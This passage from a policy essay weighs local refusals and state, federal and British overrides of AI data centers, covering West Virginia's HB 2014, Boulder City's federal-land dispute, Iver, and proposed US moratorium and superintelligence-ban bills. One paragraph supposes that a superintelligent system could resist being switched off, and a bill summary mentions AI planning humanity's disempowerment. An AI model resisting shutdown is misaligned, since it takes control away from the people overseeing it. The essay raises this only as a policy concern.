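Cambridge, Massachusetts, set a good precedent for a city using its power over a building to steer a new technology. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The city council called for a pause on the riskier experiments, and the city appointed a panel of residents to study them. The panel heard from scientists on both sides for months, then recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards, which the city wrote into law. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry.

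However, the people of Cambridge feared that something dangerous would escape from that laboratory, so they had more to fear than people in Chicago did. If an AI system gets out of control, someone living beside the data center where it was trained is in no more danger than someone a thousand miles away. Refusing the data center spares its neighbors the noise, but it protects them from AI only if it changes how AI is developed everywhere.

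### What a refusal does to AI

Moving the hypothetical 250 MW campus to another county sets AI computing back by only two to four days, so one refusal changes very little. The short delay counts equally against the claim that the refusal deprives the world of AI's benefits and the claim that it makes the world safer. An opponent of the campus who uses it to rebut the first claim has to accept that it also rebuts the second.

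Someone also has to use the delay to make a dangerous AI system safer, or it will be just as dangerous when it arrives.

If many communities refused data centers, computing power could run short, but companies would decide which uses to cut. A company short of chips can turn away customers, as Moonshot did, and keep training its next model. Ordinary users might therefore feel the shortage well before it slowed the research that opponents fear most.

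A shortage could also strengthen the companies that opponents want to weaken. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues, against the magazine's other essay, that moratoria use the methods of NIMBY politics and would probably make wealth more concentrated. A moratorium could do this by protecting whoever built first. Suppose one company runs 10 GW of data centers, while a rival runs 2 GW and plans to add 8 GW. A freeze keeps the rival at a fifth of the leader's size, and the leader can charge more for computing because nobody can add capacity.

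In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders support local debate about data centers but worry that it draws attention away from the companies' wealth and political influence. The concessions communities have won so far support this concern. Tran reports that Microsoft promised to stop taking local tax breaks and to use less water, and that Anthropic promised to cover the cost of grid upgrades. These concessions are useful, but they change how companies build data centers without limiting what they train there.

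A refusal might be right even if it changes nothing. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because what he does himself matters, not only what happens in the world. A farmer who won't sell land to an AI company can give the same reason. A town council has a harder case to make, because it may be stopping a farmer who wants to sell and doesn't share the majority's moral objection.

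The council of a town of 5,000 also has no mandate from the eight billion other people who share the risk from AI, some of whom hope it will lead to new medicines. The AI company has no mandate from them either, which is a good reason to put the question to a much larger public.

### Two identical buildings

Suppose a town receives applications for two 30 MW data centers on neighboring lots. The two would have the same fans, generators, water use and tax payments. A hospital group would use one to store scans and run diagnostic software, and an AI lab would use the other to train its next model. Most residents want to accept the hospital group's building and refuse the lab's.

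People who put up with a burden can reasonably care what it is for, so it isn't irrational to oppose a lab's data center in order to slow or steer AI. Someone who forgives an ambulance siren at 3 a.m. may not forgive an equally loud motorcycle. These opponents also aren't NIMBYs in the strict sense, since they don't want the data center built anywhere.

Zoning law gives little help to people who want to refuse data centers in order to slow or steer AI. American zoning generally regulates how people use land and how that affects the surroundings, not whether the occupant's business benefits humanity. If data centers need a special use permit, two with the same local effects would meet the code's criteria equally well, even if only one were used to develop advanced AI. Local moratoria usually serve the same limited purposes. Resilience describes towns using them to write rules on location,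 electricity, water and noise. In Merrillville, Indiana, the council president wanted a year to learn from a project under construction next door, which could teach him about local effects such as noise but very little about the risks of superintelligence.

The town has more freedom in a rezoning or a public vote, but a general limit like Trenton's 25 MW cap would block the hospital's data center as well as the lab's. To refuse only the lab's, the town would have to distinguish data centers in its law by the purpose of their computing, and then defend that distinction in court.

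Opponents who fear AI therefore have a reason to talk about water. Nuclear power offers a precedent. Federal law reserves radiation safety to the federal government, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state said it was worried about the cost of having nowhere to put the waste. The justices declined to look for a hidden motive. Citing water instead of AI may win in court, but it makes for bad negotiations, because a developer can spend millions on a cooling system that uses almost no water without changing anyone's mind.

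Enforcement would also be difficult. The hospital could rent its spare computers to the AI lab, or sell the lab its building. The hospital's diagnostic software might run on a model that the same lab trained. A building inspector can measure noise at the property line but has no practical way to tell which programs are running inside.

A dispute in Michigan resembles this example. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan a computing center in Ypsilanti Township, and some residents object to the laboratory's work on nuclear weapons as well as to the building's demand for water and power. In April 2026 the local utilities authority adopted a yearlong halt affecting data centers, according to Resilience. A utility can defend such a halt much more easily by citing the capacity of its pipes than by citing the ethics of nuclear weapons.

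A town should consider what the computing is for when it decides what to give away. It can reasonably offer the hospital a tax break or cheap public land and offer the lab neither, just as it might subsidize a clinic but not a casino. It has a much weaker case for denying the lab a permit that it would grant for an identical building.

### The federal moratorium bill

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to put the larger question to Congress. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed certain laws. Those laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, prevent new data centers from raising anyone's bills or harming the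 environment, and give affected communities the power to approve or reject data centers.

It makes sense that the bill would have the federal government decide whether AI products are safe and let towns decide about buildings. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, to try to stop companies from moving abroad.

But the bill would regulate AI only indirectly. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes it as a pause in AI development, yet companies could keep training models in their existing data centers. The bill would also stop a hospital, as well as an AI lab, from building a data center that meets its criteria. It covers any site that runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts per server rack, whatever the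 computers are for.

The conditions for lifting the halt are also demanding. Congress would have to adopt policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and no new data center could worsen climate change, which would be hard to guarantee for any that draws power from a grid with gas plants. On those terms, a halt meant to be temporary might last for decades. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could end the halt without meeting any of the conditions.

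Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes her blaming AI's harms on the lack of federal regulation. When the Senate bill appeared, the Associated Press thought it was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

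### The bill to ban superintelligence

A second bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, deals with AI directly. Proposed by Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat leading it in the House, it would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators of the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

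This bill would handle the two buildings better than a zoning board could. The hospital could go ahead if its software was permitted, and the lab would face the same rules in any town. Neighbors could then argue about the fans without also having to judge AI's risks to humanity.

The bill's definitions are a serious problem, however. It would also ban any system with just one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say current models can already automate such research, which would mean the bill outlaws AI that people already use. Casar told Roll Call and others that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. That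 would be easier to defend, but Reason notes that the current bill uses the term once and never defines it.

The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. President Trump could still veto it, and in September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

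### What would count as public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 130,000 people have signed. The one-sentence statement doesn't explain how to determine whether the public has bought in.

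A poll would be the easiest way to measure buy-in. In the forum discussion *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a supporter quotes survey results in which 64% of respondents wanted no superhuman AI until someone had shown it to be safe, and only 5% favored fast, unregulated development. That is good evidence that buy-in doesn't exist yet. Polls would be less reliable for showing that it had been reached, because results depend heavily on the question, as they seem to have in the polls on local data centers, and a company that needed 60% support for superintelligence could probably find a pollster whose questions would produce it.

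An act of Congress would be harder to manipulate, and the United States has authorized other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power, this way. But voters chose the current Congress mainly for other reasons, just as Box Elder's voters chose their commissioners. A vote in Congress would carry more weight after an election in which candidates had debated superintelligence and told voters what they would do about it.

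Even that would leave out most of the people at risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and they cannot accept the risk of extinction on behalf of Nigerians, just as a township's majority cannot accept noise on behalf of the woman beside the chillers. Sanders seems to agree, since he said when announcing the superintelligence bill that people throughout the world must determine the future. But no institution exists that would let them do so. A treaty would include other governments, though many of them are not elected. A world citizens' assembly would be more representative, but with 1,000 members it would seat about one person in eight million, and Lafont's objection to blind deference would apply most strongly.

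A reasonable minimum would be for elected legislatures in the countries developing superintelligence to approve it after independent scientists have published their estimates of the danger, and for an agreement to give other countries a real chance to object. The estimates should come first because people can't give informed approval to a risk that experts can't yet describe.

The approval would also have to come early. A town that volunteers for nuclear waste can withdraw until a set point, and a county that regrets a data center can still refuse the next one. If a superintelligent system could resist being switched off, the last chance to withdraw would come before anyone turned it on, and perhaps before anyone finished training it. A company that built the system first and asked afterward would be asking too late for people to refuse.

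## When governments override a local refusal

A higher government can often override a town's refusal of a data center, whether the town objects to noise or to AI. An American state can do so by statute, and the federal government can do so most easily on land it owns. In Britain, ministers can reverse a council's refusal on individual projects. Some of these overrides are much easier to defend than others, because they differ in who decides, what reasons the decision-maker must give and whether anyone can challenge the decision.

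### West Virginia's law

Under the US Constitution, towns and counties have no powers of their own. In *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907) the Supreme Court held that a state may shrink or abolish its local governments even if residents object. Some state constitutions give more protection. In 2013 Pennsylvania's supreme court struck down parts of a law that forced towns to allow gas drilling in every zoning district, partly because the state's constitution, unlike West Virginia's, gives people a right to clean air and pure water.

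West Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2014 in April 2025. It applies to "high impact" data centers, which the West Virginia Data Economy Office's *High Impact Data Center Program* defines as those whose computing equipment draws 90 MW or more. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21b* (2025) bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise, lighting or land-use rules to a certified project, requiring a building permit for it or sending an inspector. The developer must still follow the State Building Code and get state environmental permits, but the section sets no noise limit to replace the local ones.

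The size threshold leaves a town in control of an 80 MW data center but gives it almost no control over a 250 MW campus, so residents lose their say when the effects on them become large. It also gives a developer planning 80 MW a reason to add 10 MW to avoid most local control.

Certification takes 14 days and is based on the project's size and type. No official has to consider whether the state needs the project, whether the site suits it or whether the county objects. Anything the company marks as confidential business information is exempt from public records requests.

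The legislature cited jobs, tax revenue and uniform statewide rules as its reasons. Republican delegate Clay Riley argued that large data centers affect all of West Virginia and that a single town or county shouldn't be able to stop investment, according to Insurance Journal. His argument holds for jobs and revenue, which cross county lines, but less so for noise, which mostly stays within the county.

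### Tucker County

On March 18, 2025, the day lawmakers introduced the bill, the company Fundamental Data applied for a state air permit for a gas power plant in Tucker County, between the small towns of Thomas and Davis. A resident, Pamela Moe, came across the legal notice in her newspaper about a week later. The mayor of Davis and the president of the county commission hadn't heard of the project. The company had blacked out the number of turbines and the type of pollution controls in its application, and the state later allowed the company to keep them confidential.

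Two House Democrats tried to restore local authority on March 31, but the chamber rejected their amendment by voice vote. The House passed the bill 88 to 12 the next day. The legislature gave it final approval on April 12, 25 days after its introduction. The next day, nearly 300 people met in the Davis fire hall, many of them hearing about the bill for the first time. Residents petitioned Governor Patrick Morrisey to veto the bill, but he signed it on April 30. In May the developers told *The Wall Street Journal* that the complex could cover 10,000 acres.

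The governor's spokesman later said that the state's environmental agency had given the public plenty of chances to take part. At a meeting that lasted almost five hours, the agency's engineers explained that they could consider air pollution but not noise, light, water or zoning. When one of them suggested that residents speak to their local officials, someone in the crowd shouted that those officials had "been cut out of the process."

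West Virginia's law removed the power to refuse the project before local officials in Tucker County knew there was anything to decide, so no local government there refused it. This is harder to defend than overruling a town that has held a hearing and given its reasons, because nobody weighed the community's reasons against the state's.

Counties did win one change to the bill, which originally sent all the property tax from these projects to the state. After three hours of testimony from county officials, a Senate committee amended it to give the host county a share. *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments, and Schools* (Allen, Bastress and O'Leary, 2025) lists the final division of the tax on the value a data center adds: 50% goes to a fund for cutting the state income tax, 30% to the host county, 10% to all counties by population, and 5% each to a state grant fund and an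 electric grid fund.

Two of the three authors work for a policy center critical of the law, but their arithmetic is easy to follow. Under the old rules, a $2 billion data center in Tucker County would have brought the county commission about $6.2 million a year and the schools $9.3 million. Under the new rules, the commission would get $4.7 million and the schools nothing. State aid would replace most of the schools' loss, but the authors calculate that the schools would still be $1.9 million a year worse off, or $1,914 per pupil.

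The division of the tax money moves the gains away from the people who bear the noise. It doesn't subsidize the industry, because the developer pays the same tax rate as any other business. If the hypothetical 250 MW campus paid its $25 million a year in West Virginia, the host county would keep $7.5 million. That would still be five times the neighbors' $1.5 million in harm, but the section doesn't require anyone to compensate them.

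Taking the revenue may also make counties less willing to host data centers. Eddie Gochenour, president of the Berkeley County Commission, told senators that his county wouldn't have worked to attract a data center if officials had known how much tax revenue they would lose. Allen and colleagues argue that the division of revenue is unconstitutional because the state may levy only one cent of property tax per $100 of value, and the law in effect turns local taxes into state ones. A court that agreed could strike down the tax provisions and leave the ban on local zoning in place.

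### Federal land in Boulder City

The federal government doesn't need a state's permission to use land it owns. The Constitution gives Congress power over federal property, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power has practically no limits. State environmental rules can still apply to a private company on federal land, but a city generally can't use its zoning code to forbid what a federal agency has allowed there. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Interior Department, manages about 245 million acres, mostly in the West.

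Boulder City, Nevada, has fewer than 15,000 residents. In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management let Townsite Solar 2 build a solar farm on 88.5 acres of federal land within the city limits. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) reports that the company asked in 2025 to build a data center there instead. The data center would draw up to 167 MW. The company also asked the city for a site on city-owned land less than half a mile away.

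The planning commission voted 6–1 in May 2026 against recommending the city site. Steven Morris, the only member in favor, said he wasn't endorsing the project, according to Boulder City Review's *Boulder City Planning Commission rejects plan for data center*. The vote was advisory, and the city council still had to decide. The developer told the press that it might build on the federal land if the council said no (Las Vegas Weekly's *Boulder City residents rally against data center*).

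Solis (2026), in *Developer withdraws Boulder City data center, signals move to federal land*, reported that the developer withdrew its application to the city after the BLM approved the federal site on June 26. The withdrawal came before the council could vote. The BLM held no public hearing and, according to the city, never spoke to it. Plautz (2026), in *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center*, notes that the project would have relied on the city's emergency services without paying anything into its budget. The city had expected a lease worth at least $1.47 million for a site on its own land. The company said it would make sure the city could still receive some revenue, but the city had no lease to enforce on federal land.

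Boulder City and two environmental groups appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges inside the Interior Department. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. News From The States reported that the BLM had filled in a checklist instead of doing a new study, and had concluded that the 2023 study of the solar farm was sufficient because both projects were industrial, mostly electrical and on the same acreage.

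On September 1, administrative judge David Gunter halted the project pending the appeal. He pointed out that a solar farm supplies power to the grid and a data center takes power from it. The BLM had also given both projects a construction time of "12 to 18 months", although the solar farm needed 12 months and the data center 18. According to Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), the board found that this wording hid a 50% increase in construction impacts.

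Gunter also considered whether stopping the project would harm the national interest, a question few officials have asked so directly about a single project. He accepted that building data centers matters to the country, but found that neither the developer nor the BLM had shown that stopping this one would be a "major setback", according to The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026).

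Heath reports that the board threw out the approval in October, so in early December the project had no valid federal permit. Beatty Wozniak, a law firm that works for energy companies, stresses that the board objected to the shortcut, not to the data center. NEPA requires an agency to study the harm a project would do but not to avoid it, so the BLM could write a proper study and approve the same buildings. The November vote, in which nearly 71% of voters said no, wouldn't prevent this either, because it covered roughly 14,000 acres of city land and not the federal parcel.

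### What federal powers can do on private land

Most data centers stand on private land, where the federal government has less power than its announcements suggest. The BLM's notice, *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*, cited President Trump's Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 2025). The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to support data centers with loans, grants and tax incentives and to speed up their permits.

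A president can direct how agencies use the powers Congress gave them, but he can't repeal NEPA or a county's zoning code by executive order. If a data center on private farmland needs a rezoning and no federal permit, the developer can get at most money from the order. In the Boulder City case, the board weighed the national AI priority and then applied the same standard it uses for pipelines.

On April 20, 2026, Trump used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War, to declare large-scale energy infrastructure essential to national defense (*Presidential Determination No. 2026-09*). The section he invoked lets the Energy Department make grants, loans and purchase commitments (Pillsbury, 2026). Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* (2026) notes that it doesn't require companies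 to do anything. Counties also kept whatever power they had to refuse a gas plant.

The Act normally requires the president to find that industry wouldn't supply what the country needs in time without federal help. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers* (2026) reports that the April determinations waived the Act's usual conditions, which include this finding. So the administration invoked a national emergency while exempting itself from the legal duty to show that its help was necessary.

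Congress could go much further. Data centers serve customers in every state, which probably brings them within its power over interstate commerce, and it has limited local zoning before. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 dealt with towns that were refusing cell phone towers. It left the decision with local zoning boards but restricted how they could make it:

- A town must act on an application within a reasonable time.
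- It must put a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence.
- It may not favor one phone company over a competitor without good reason.
- It may not refuse a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal limits.
- Its decisions may not have the effect of prohibiting wireless service.

A company that thinks a town has broken these rules has 30 days to sue, and the court must hear the case quickly. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against Roswell, Georgia, which had turned down a tower but didn't publish its reasons, in detailed meeting minutes, until 26 days later. That left the company four days to decide whether to sue.

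A similar law for data centers would let a town refuse one for its noise or its demand on the local water supply, but only if the town produced evidence. That would be better than both West Virginia's law and a council that votes no because residents at the meeting are angry. But the model fits data centers badly in two ways. A phone network needs a tower every few miles, so one town's refusal leaves a gap in coverage, whereas a data center can usually go somewhere else. And Congress could stop towns from refusing towers over radio emissions because a federal agency already limited those emissions. No federal agency sets a noise limit for data centers, and the Environmental Protection Agency lost the funding for its noise office in the early 1980s. If Congress forbade towns to consider noise before it had written a standard, the neighbors would have no protection.

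### Bills in Congress

So far few people in Washington have proposed taking zoning power away from towns. In December 2025 Trump ordered his staff to draft a law that would preempt many state AI laws, but told them to leave state rules on data center infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reform.

Bills that favor developers mostly deal with federal reviews. The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would narrow what agencies must study under NEPA and cut the time for suing over a federal approval from as long as six years to 150 days. The shorter deadline wouldn't have stopped Boulder City from appealing, since the city acted within weeks. The act would also give courts less room to block a project over a flawed study. Senator Tom Cotton has proposed exempting off-grid power systems from most federal electricity regulation, which would make on-site gas plants easier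 to build. Neither bill would give a developer a permit that a county had refused.

Neither Representative Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act nor the Sanders moratorium bill deals with federal land in the way Boulder City needed. Dina Titus (2026), who represents the area in Congress, wrote to the Bureau of Land Management in July demanding public consultation on data center projects on federal land. She is also working on a bill to make the agency disclose its data center reviews and stop it from putting data centers on land it had approved for another use.

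### A British minister reverses a refusal

If a council in England refuses a project, the developer can appeal to the national government. A planning inspector usually decides the appeal, but a minister can take over an important one. In that case, the inspector hears evidence from both sides and writes a recommendation, and the minister publishes a decision with reasons. Anyone with a sufficient interest in the case can ask the High Court to review whether the decision was lawful.

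In 2024, Buckinghamshire Council refused permission for a large data center on a former landfill at Iver, beside the M25 motorway. The site is in the Green Belt, where national policy restricts building. Angela Rayner, then the minister in charge of planning, took over the appeal and approved the project in July 2025. The government argued that the country's need for more data centers outweighed the harm to the Green Belt. Iver is next to Slough, which has one of Europe's largest clusters of data centers, and cloud companies want new capacity near their existing buildings. That gave the minister a better argument for this site than the BLM had for Boulder City.

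Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, took the government to court for approving the data center without a full environmental impact assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded that its decision was legally flawed and that the court should quash the permission. The government had decided the project didn't need an assessment because certain measures would limit the environmental effects, but it hadn't made sure the developer would have to carry out those measures.

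When a court quashes a minister's approval, the appeal returns to the government, and the council's refusal is not restored. The government can approve the project again if it does the work properly. As in Boulder City, opponents won on procedure, and the original decision-makers may get to decide again.

### What would justify an override

An outvoted resident can have good reason to accept a decision if the procedure treated her fairly. The same may be true of a town that a state or national government overrules. But the town has lost more, since most of its voters may have been on the losing side and the people who outvoted them live elsewhere. The town's residents can fairly ask for several things in return for accepting the decision.

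The government should give its reasons publicly so residents can judge them. Those reasons should explain why the country needs this data center in this town, not only why it needs AI or data centers in general.

The government should also show that the override is necessary, which it can't do while the developer still has reasonable alternatives to try. Gunter applied something close to this test in Boulder City.

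Whoever decides should answer to voters, including those in the host community. When Congress overrode Nevada's veto of Yucca Mountain, every member's vote was on record and Nevada's representatives could argue against the override. A regional land manager who signs a checklist takes on much less responsibility. Elections alone aren't enough, though. Tucker County has about 0.4% of West Virginia's population, and most voters elsewhere in the state have little reason to punish a legislator over what happens there. Someone outside the government that wants the project should be able to review the decision and stop it.

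The last two demands are that the government see that people are compensated and that it spread burdens fairly over time. If it makes people accept noise so that others can benefit, they should be compensated, for the reasons Nozick gave, before anyone's income tax falls. Hansson's rule permits imposing a risk only within an equitable system, and a system is not equitable if the state keeps sending projects to the same few places because they can't resist.

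| Condition | West Virginia's law in Tucker County | Federal approval in Boulder City | Ministerial approval at Iver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | For the law, but not for any one project | Hardly any before approval | Yes, in a published decision |
| Necessity | Not considered | Not shown, according to the judge | Partly, because of the link to Slough |
| Accountable decision-maker | Elected legislators, few of them from the area | Agency officials | A minister who answers to Parliament |
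| Independent review | Of the air permit, but not the siting | Yes, though inside the same department | Yes, in the High Court |
| Compensation | A share of tax for the county, nothing required for neighbors | Nothing guaranteed | No general right for neighbors |
| Fair distribution | No limit on how much one county must take | Not considered | Doubtful, given the existing cluster |

None of the three overrides meets all the conditions. Iver comes closest, because the English procedure let the council refuse, required the minister to explain why she disagreed, and let a court review her explanation. West Virginia's law does worst, because it applies to every future project above 90 MW regardless of the facts, although it is democratic in the ordinary sense: the legislature debated it in public and passed it by a wide margin. The original approval in Boulder City was about as bad, and the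 result was better only because of the appeal.

### An override that works differently

A 1969 Massachusetts housing law meets more of the conditions. If a town refuses a permit for housing with a share of subsidized homes, the developer can appeal to a state committee. The committee can order the town to grant the permit unless local concerns outweigh the regional need for housing. But a town where at least 10% of the homes are already subsidized can generally refuse without being overruled. Many towns have hated the law, but when opponents put its repeal on the ballot in 2010, 58% of the state's voters chose to keep it.

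A state could treat data centers in the same way. If it needed 3,000 MW of new capacity and twelve counties had suitable land and spare power, each county's share would be 250 MW. If a county refused a project, the developer could appeal to a state board. A county that already had a 250 MW campus would win automatically, while a county with none would have to justify its objection to the site. Every county would know its obligation in advance, and neighbors with better lawyers couldn't leave a poor county with four campuses.

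Massachusetts had good evidence that its towns were keeping out housing the region needed. But as long as refused data centers mostly find other sites, a state would have trouble showing a similar need to put 3,000 MW of them in unwilling counties when willing ones might take them.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of data centers can reasonably object to testing necessity one project at a time, because no single project would ever pass. One 250 MW campus is a tiny part of the national total, so a judge could always find that the country would manage without it, even if the country badly needed two hundred of them. The Massachusetts approach largely avoids this problem, because the state first establishes the need for the whole program, and the appeal concerns only whether a particular county should meet part of it.

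They can also object to the delay. Beatty Wozniak advises developers on federal land to allow 12 to 24 months for appeals. In the invented example used earlier, where a working campus is worth $100 million a year, a two-year wait would cost about $116 million. Deadlines like those in the Telecommunications Act would reduce that cost and keep the review. Much of the delay in Boulder City was avoidable. The BLM approved the project quickly by skipping the study, and by October the developer had lost its approval and had to start again.

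Massachusetts passed its housing law because some suburbs were using zoning to keep out poorer families, and the federal government has overruled local majorities that wanted segregated schools. Anyone who approves of those overrides accepts that a local majority's decision can be wrong enough for a higher government to reverse it. Opponents of data centers may still object that an override imposes on people what they refused, even if it meets every condition. A town that doesn't want to hear fans at night has done nothing comparable to those suburbs or segregationist majorities, so the government needs a much stronger case that an override is necessary.

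A more practical worry is that officials will treat the conditions as paperwork. The BLM could hold a hearing in Boulder City, write 400 pages about the desert tortoise, and approve the data center unchanged. Procedural requirements can't prevent that. The necessity and compensation conditions are harder to satisfy on paper, because a reviewer can check whether the developer looked at other sites and whether the neighbors have been paid. But Congress or a state legislature would have to write those two conditions into law for courts to enforce them, since under NEPA a judge can review only whether the agency adequately studied the environmental effects.
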